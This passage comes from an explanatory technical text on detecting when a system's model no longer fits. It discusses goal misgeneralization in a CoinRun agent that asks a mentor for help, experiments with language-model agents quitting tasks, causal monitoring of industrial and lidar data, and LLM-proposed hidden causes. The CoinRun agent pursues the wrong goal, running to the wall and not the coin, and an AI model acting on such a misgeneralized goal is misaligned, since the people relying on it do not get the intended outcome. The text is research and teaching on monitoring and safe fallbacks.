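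Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports that elaborate OOD detectors were worse than a simple heuristic at detecting this problem. The primary source is a 2026 paper by Pavel Czempin, Plaut and colleagues, which Plaut lists as under submission and available on request. The preliminary version, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is public and explains more about why the detectors failed.

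Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent that they had trained on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked, the expert chose the next action. They compared three ways of deciding when to ask:

- **Uncertainty.** The agent asks if its action probabilities show low confidence.
- **Anomaly detection.** The agent asks if Deep SVDD, a method that learns a boundary around ordinary inputs, finds the image or the agent's internal features unusual.
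- **Chance.** The agent asks with a fixed probability at every step, whatever it sees.

All three methods did better than never asking for help. For the same number of requests, asking at random clearly beat the uncertainty scores and did about as well as anomaly detection. With the uncertainty scores, the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the wall and rarely when it met the coin. Random requests came earlier, when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

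Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, made the agent ask for help in about 20 per cent of steps on the changed levels too. That match would be reassuring on ordinary data, but on the changed levels it suggests that moving the coin hardly affected the scores.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the changed levels to decide when to ask for help. Both far outperformed the other methods. The controller that received the raw image asked in 11.4 per cent of steps with a coin present and never without one. The other received only the agent's internal features, and it asked near ledges regardless of where the coin was. The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, much as the wheel feature was missing in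 the car and truck example.

In the 2026 experiments, once the agent asks for help, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level. Two simple rules did best: asking when the highest action probability is low, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble of models did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand over control. The rule based on action probability did worse than random asking in 2024, so its rank seems to depend on the set-up.

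The fixed-probability rule is the heuristic in Plaut's claim. It works because an agent that has spent a long time on a level has probably gone wrong, and is also more likely to have asked for help by then. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, many requests would come too late.

A causal model with a variable for the coin's position could flag the level from its first frame, because the coin would lie outside the range of positions recorded for it. But someone would have to think to include that variable, and these experiments did not test such a check. The experiments do show why it is useful to compare any monitor with an alarm that sounds equally often but ignores the input, and to judge both by what happens after they sound.

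### Responding to a warning

A monitor can trigger four main responses. It can make the system abstain from a prediction or action, ask a person, switch to a safe fallback, or gather another measurement. The best choice depends on the kind of misfit:

| Misfit | First response | If the decision can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but covered event | Log it | Carry on |
| Broken mechanism or faulty sensor | Take a measurement that separates the two, such as the pressure drop | Use a fallback that doesn't rely on the suspect reading |
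| Untested region | Abstain, then run a trial if it is safe | Return to the tested range |
| Possible missing cause | Ask a person who knows the plant | Run at reduced output |
| Surviving graphs disagree about an action | Abstain, then try a small reversible change | Choose an action that is safe under every graph |

The easiest response to an alarm is often to take another measurement. In the example where 15 per cent of alarms are right, requiring a second check with the same error rates to agree raises that figure to 77 per cent, but lowers the share of misfits caught from 90 to 81 per cent. Both results assume that the two checks' errors are independent, so a second reading from the same stuck gauge would not help.

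Abstaining is safe only where doing nothing is safe, which may be true for a valve but not for a car at speed. Hodge and colleagues describe fallbacks that keep the system running at reduced performance. They also caution that a blurred road sign may need a different response from a sign the system has never seen. This is a reason to include the kind of misfit in the warning.

A person may take too long to answer, so Plaut recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives. Plaut also recommends caution about experiments. For example, if one of two untried actions leads to a good outcome forever and the other to a bad one, the agent cannot safely learn which is which by trial and error, but a mentor who knows can tell it. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some errors cannot be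 undone. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar each situation is, which no real detector can do.

Plaut and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could abstain by quitting their tasks. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3. Instructions that listed when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. They did not test instructions that urge safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come partly from the reminder to be careful.

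## Using alarms to find missing causes

Some alarms stay unexplained after a technician has checked the meter and the pipe and found both working. If such alarms keep coming, the causal model probably lacks a variable or an arrow. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) lists unmonitored outside factors, such as weather and changing workloads, and gaps in sensor coverage as common reasons. Engineers can use the alarms to look for what is missing:

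1. **Collect** the alarms, each with its time, readings and scores.
2. **Group** alarms that resemble one another.
3. **Rule out chance and recording errors.** Compare the size of each group with the number of false alarms to expect, and check the original records.
4. **Propose** a missing cause or arrow that would explain a group.
5. **Measure** the proposed cause, during ordinary readings as well as during alarms.
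6. **Refit** the mechanisms that the new cause affects.
7. **Test** the revised model on data that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose the hidden second pump, which adds 20 to the flow, runs 5 per cent of the time. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the flow alarm sounds when the flow is more than 12.9 away from its predicted value. At one reading a minute, a correct model would produce about 14 alarms a day, but this one produces about 80. About 73 of these are for flows above the prediction and 7 for flows below it, whereas chance would produce equal numbers. The high flows exceed the prediction by about 20 on average, and according to the plant's log, the second pump was running at most of those times. The engineers fit a switch sensor to the pump, add an arrow from pump to flow, and refit the rule as F = 2V + 20 × (pump on). Over the following week, the alarm rate returns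 to 1 per cent. If they had recorded the pump only during alarms, they could not have told whether it also ran when the flow was normal.

A monitor with a causal model can group alarms by the mechanism that raised them and the direction of the error. Researchers who study image classifiers have to group errors in other ways. According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods clustered a network's failures by their internal features, then had a person or a captioning program describe each cluster. Large clusters can mix several problems. In an example from *CB-SLICE* (2026), errors on blond men may include separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) recommends searching for groups in separate validation data, because deep networks fit their training data too closely for the remaining errors to be informative.

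Grouping also provides enough cases to study how a fault behaves. Suhr and colleagues model a changed mechanism as a random value unrelated to the variable's parents, because there are usually too few examples of one type of failure to fit anything better. With 73 similar alarms, engineers can use the comparison in "Finding which causal relation an input breaks" to tell a steeper slope from a constant surplus.

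### Flagging unusual lidar scenes

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) carried out most of this procedure on real data. They started with the expert network for lidar described in "Writing the causal model and testing it against data" and looked for triggering conditions that it lacked. A triggering condition is a feature of a traffic situation that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view. On a curved road, a slower vehicle ahead is a triggering condition because the radar detects it late.

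Adee and colleagues divided their data at random into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. For each object in the test data, they looked up the probability of the recorded outcome given the values of its parents. They then worked out what share of the training objects had an outcome at least as improbable. Many objects share the same table entry, so this p-value is a range:

p_min = L / (M + 1) and p_max = (L + E + 1) / (M + 1)

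Here M is the number of training objects, L is the number with a less probable outcome, and E is the number with an equally probable one. Each object counts as the fraction of its range that lies below 0.05.

Suppose there are 999 training objects. The system misses 19 of the 959 in plain view and 20 of the 40 that are largely hidden.

| Test object | Probability of the outcome | Range of p | Counts as |
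|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view, missed | 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 | 1 |
| Largely hidden, missed or detected | 0.5 | 0.019 to 0.06 | 0.76 |
| In plain view, detected | 0.98 | 0.059 to 1 | 0 |

The test adds up these values for all objects in a scene and flags the scene if

total > 0.05 × number of objects

One missed object in plain view is therefore enough to flag any scene with fewer than 20 objects. The middle row shows a weakness in the test: a largely hidden object counts as unusual even if the system detects it, although under the model detection and a miss are equally likely. The test does not distinguish surprising outcomes from uncommon conditions, so a flagged scene may contain no missed detections.

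The test flagged an average of 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine them all.

### What the experts saw

The number of flagged scenes varied with the random division of the data. Adee and colleagues gave the experts the scenes from the divisions with the most flags:

| Variable tested | Flagged scenes | Experts named a possible new condition | No explanation found |
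|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 62 | 33 | 29 |
| Occlusion | 121 | 65 | 56 |
| Reflection | 23 | 13 | 10 |

For missed detections, the experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, the division of the road into lanes 13 times, and vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times. They named driving context (highway or town) 7 times and cars loaded on a trailer 5 times. Lane height, construction work and a road divider came up less often. A scene could have several explanations.

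The list also includes eight labelling errors, which make a correct detection look like a miss in the records but do not cause missed detections. A person looking at the scene can tell a labelling error from a real miss, but the network cannot, because none of its variables depends on a missed detection. Adee and colleagues do not report how many of the 33 scenes had a labelling error as their only explanation, so the number with a possible new condition could be from 25 to 33.

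The experts examined only flagged scenes, which makes the counts hard to interpret. They mentioned traffic density in 20 of the 62 scenes, or 32 per cent. If 30 per cent of all scenes have traffic dense enough to notice, we would expect about 19 such scenes in a random sample of 62. Mixing in some unflagged scenes, without telling the experts which were which, would have shown whether dense traffic was more common among the flagged ones.

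Adee and colleagues call the unexplained scenes acceptable random occurrences, meaning only that the experts could not identify a new condition. They add that such a condition might still be present.

### Refitting the network

Adee and colleagues chose three conditions to add to the network: traffic density, vehicle activity and driving context. The experts had named them relatively often, and the data already had labels for them. For each change, they relearned the probability tables and counted flagged scenes again. They also tried removing truncation, one of the original causes.

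| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density → missed detection | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity → missed detection | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Driving context → missed detection | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation removed as a cause of missed detection | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

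The formal rule depends only on whether the count went up or down. The experts then decided whether the change was convincing, with no fixed minimum size. They accepted two arrows from traffic density, which makes it a common cause of occlusion and missed detections in the revised network.

The result for driving context was inconclusive because the data had only 863 urban points, against 199,645 highway points. A random fifth of the urban points is about 173, too few to test how the lidar behaves in towns. Elsewhere the paper describes the data as around twenty thousand instances, about a tenth of the two counts combined, and does not explain the difference.

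### What a lower count can mean

The 24.5 per cent drop has three possible explanations. Dense traffic may cause the system to miss objects, it may be correlated with something else that does, or the larger tables may have changed the count without improving the model.

The last explanation is a serious possibility because the test ranks each outcome against the training outcomes under the same model. About 5 per cent of test outcomes will therefore count as unusual whether the model is good or bad. Adding a variable changes which outcomes these are and how they are spread across scenes.

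Suppose every scene has eight objects and the system misses 10 per cent of all objects at random. Each miss then counts as 0.5, which is enough to flag the scene, so the test flags 57 per cent of scenes. Now we toss a coin for every scene and add the result to the network as a cause of misses, although it has no effect on them. By chance, the estimated miss rate will be slightly lower for one side of the coin, perhaps 9.9 per cent instead of 10.1. Misses on that side now rank as the rarest outcomes and count as 1, while misses on the other side count as close to 0. As a result, the test flags only 28 per cent of scenes.

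Adding a real cause to the model, however, may not change the number of scenes flagged. Suppose the miss rate is 30 per cent in the densest tenth of scenes and 2 per cent elsewhere, or 4.8 per cent overall. Every miss counts as unusual whether or not the model includes traffic density, so the test flags 23 per cent of scenes either way.

Traffic density may still be relevant despite these examples, since more vehicles plausibly hide one another more often. The increases for vehicle activity and reflection also show that an extra variable does not always lower the count. But the count needs a control, so engineers could shuffle the density labels among scenes, refit the network, and see whether the count falls as much as it does with the real labels. They could also compare the probability each network assigns to the outcomes in new data. In the last example, adding traffic density makes the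 outcomes for 1,000 new objects about e^43 times as probable, while adding a coin toss would not make them more probable.

### Causes and stand-ins

Even if the improvement is real, traffic density may not be the cause. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, missing variable might explain its apparent effect. A proxy for the real cause can be good enough for predictions on the same roads, but engineers who use it to design a remedy may make the system worse.

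Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, illustrate this with invented data on a camera. Weather influences both the brightness of objects and how often the camera system misses them. These are the miss rates that follow from their tables:

| Brightness | Miss rate in the records | Miss rate if engineers set this brightness |
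|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In the records, bright objects are missed least often, but mainly because they tend to appear in sunshine. An engineer who relied on the records would add a filter to brighten the pictures, and the overall miss rate would rise from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. A filter that shifts pictures towards medium brightness would lower the rate to 5.39 per cent.

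In another invented example, traffic density affects both occlusion and a second sensor, much as it affects occlusion and misses in the revised lidar network. Going by the records, eliminating occlusion would reduce missed objects by a factor of 2.49, but the true factor is 1.97.

Engineers could test the arrow from traffic density directly by keeping one target car in plain view at a fixed distance on a test track and varying the number of other cars around it. If the miss rate changes, density affects detection in some way other than by hiding the target. Misses are uncommon, so the experiment would take many trials. Engineers would need about 430 at each density to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

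New recordings would be a weaker but still useful test, especially if they came from roads where density varies independently of road type and speed. The original study instead took both the flagged scenes and the retest data from the same recordings, and Adee and colleagues note that training and test sets are usually highly correlated. They also assume that rare kinds of scene occur in the test data but not in the training data, which a random split cannot ensure.

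### Automated proposals

Experts can propose only the causes they think of, and studying scenes takes time. Language models may help propose missing causes. *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (2024) tested them on causal graphs with missing variables and found them promising at inferring those variables, especially mediators, which lie on the path between a cause and its effect.

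Measuring a proposed cause can be as hard as thinking of it. Adee and colleagues had no labels for cars on trailers or for construction work, so they could not test those proposals. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that might reduce this problem. The system collects cases that the known factors explain badly. A language model then proposes new factors and extracts their values from the text or image for each case. A causal discovery algorithm tests the factors, and the results guide the next round of proposals.

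Without such tests, a language model may suggest almost anything. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) generated data in which the level of radon in a house depended on the floor and on uranium in the ground. They gave a language model a statistical model that left out the floor, and made two irrelevant variables, county and soil, available as well. When the language model's criticisms were not tested, the revised statistical models often included every available variable. In the tested version, the language model wrote 20 programs, each computing a summary of the data. The researchers compared the results with those from data simulated by the statistical model, and corrected for the number of tests. Five differences were significant, and four correctly pointed to the floor. The fifth correctly showed that the statistical model got the range of radon levels wrong, but did not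 identify the missing cause.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldAbduct, a program that goes further by testing its proposals experimentally. It supports language-model agents that use business software, where an action can have side effects that the software does not report. After a task, one language model searches the record for signs of a hidden rule. Another tests the proposed rule in a fresh copy of the software, using up to 50 actions, and may revise it up to three times. WorldAbduct stores a rule only if the experiment supports it, whereas WorldCloner changes its rules after a single contrary observation.

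In one case, an agent had registered six devices at prices from $5,000 to $10,500. The automatic checker reported that the software had stored the $10,500 device at $12,575, and listed no other errors. WorldAbduct inferred that the other five prices were correct and proposed that the software raises prices above $10,000. In fact, the checker had stopped at the first error. When WorldAbduct registered new devices at $9,000 and $10,000, the software stored them at $10,850 and $12,000. The revised rule was

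stored price = 1.15 × submitted price + 500

and it held for every price tested between $5,000 and $20,000. WorldAbduct also found that a later correction to the price was stored as entered, which gave agents a way to fix the error.

Across four language models, WorldAbduct ran 64 such checks, averaging 13 to 19 actions each, depending on the model. The checks supported 50 proposals as first stated and 8 after revision, and left 6 unresolved. None counted as rejected because the program has no such outcome. After merging duplicates, Gao and colleagues compared the remaining 54 rules with the software's hidden rules. They judged 49 fully correct, while the other 5 had the right mechanism but the wrong conditions.

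The next table gives the percentage of 20 test tasks that agents completed without breaking company policy:

| Language model | No learned rules | Best other learning method | WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Kimi-K3 | 25 | 65 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30 | 65 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 75 | 80 |

When Gao and colleagues stored the proposals for GLM-5.3-Flash without checking them, its score fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The agent still completed 80 per cent of tasks but broke policy more often. Each setting was run once on 20 tasks, so the 10-point drop represents two tasks, and the comparison with the hidden rules is stronger evidence than the task scores. However, the comparison measures errors in the stored rules, not how many hidden rules WorldAbduct failed to find.

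WorldAbduct can experiment freely because it works in a copy of the software. Engineers cannot fill a highway with traffic to test an idea, but they could test some conditions in a simulator or on a test track.

### Why fewer alarms do not show that the model is complete

The alarm rate depends on the threshold as well as on the model. Suppose the engineers never find the hidden pump and instead set a new threshold from recent readings, including those with the pump running. They would have to raise the threshold from 12.9 to about 24 to bring the alarm rate down from 5.6 to 1 per cent. The model would still lack the pump, and the monitor would miss about 80 per cent of other faults that add 20 to the flow, compared with 8 per cent at the old threshold.

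The alarm rate also depends on where the system has operated. A car that drives mostly on highways may produce few alarms while its model lacks several causes that matter in towns. A condition that occurs in one scene in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 scenes. Adee and colleagues point out that traffic can change, so new conditions may appear even if the original list was sufficient. Some missing causes also raise no alarm, as explained in "Recognising inputs the causal model does not cover".

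Statisticians roughly estimate the chance that the next find will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of finds. In the lidar study, the experts named explanations for missed detections 90 times, and only the road divider came up exactly once, so the estimate is about 1 per cent. But this covers only conditions that these experts can recognise, on roads like those in the data, and they could not explain 29 of the 62 scenes.

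Adee and colleagues write that their network may still be incomplete after several rounds of revision, and that stopping when the number of flagged scenes is low enough and the experts are satisfied may not produce a robust model. Unexplained alarms are therefore worth keeping on file. Whenever engineers add a new cause to the model, they can measure it in those old cases and see whether it explains any of them.
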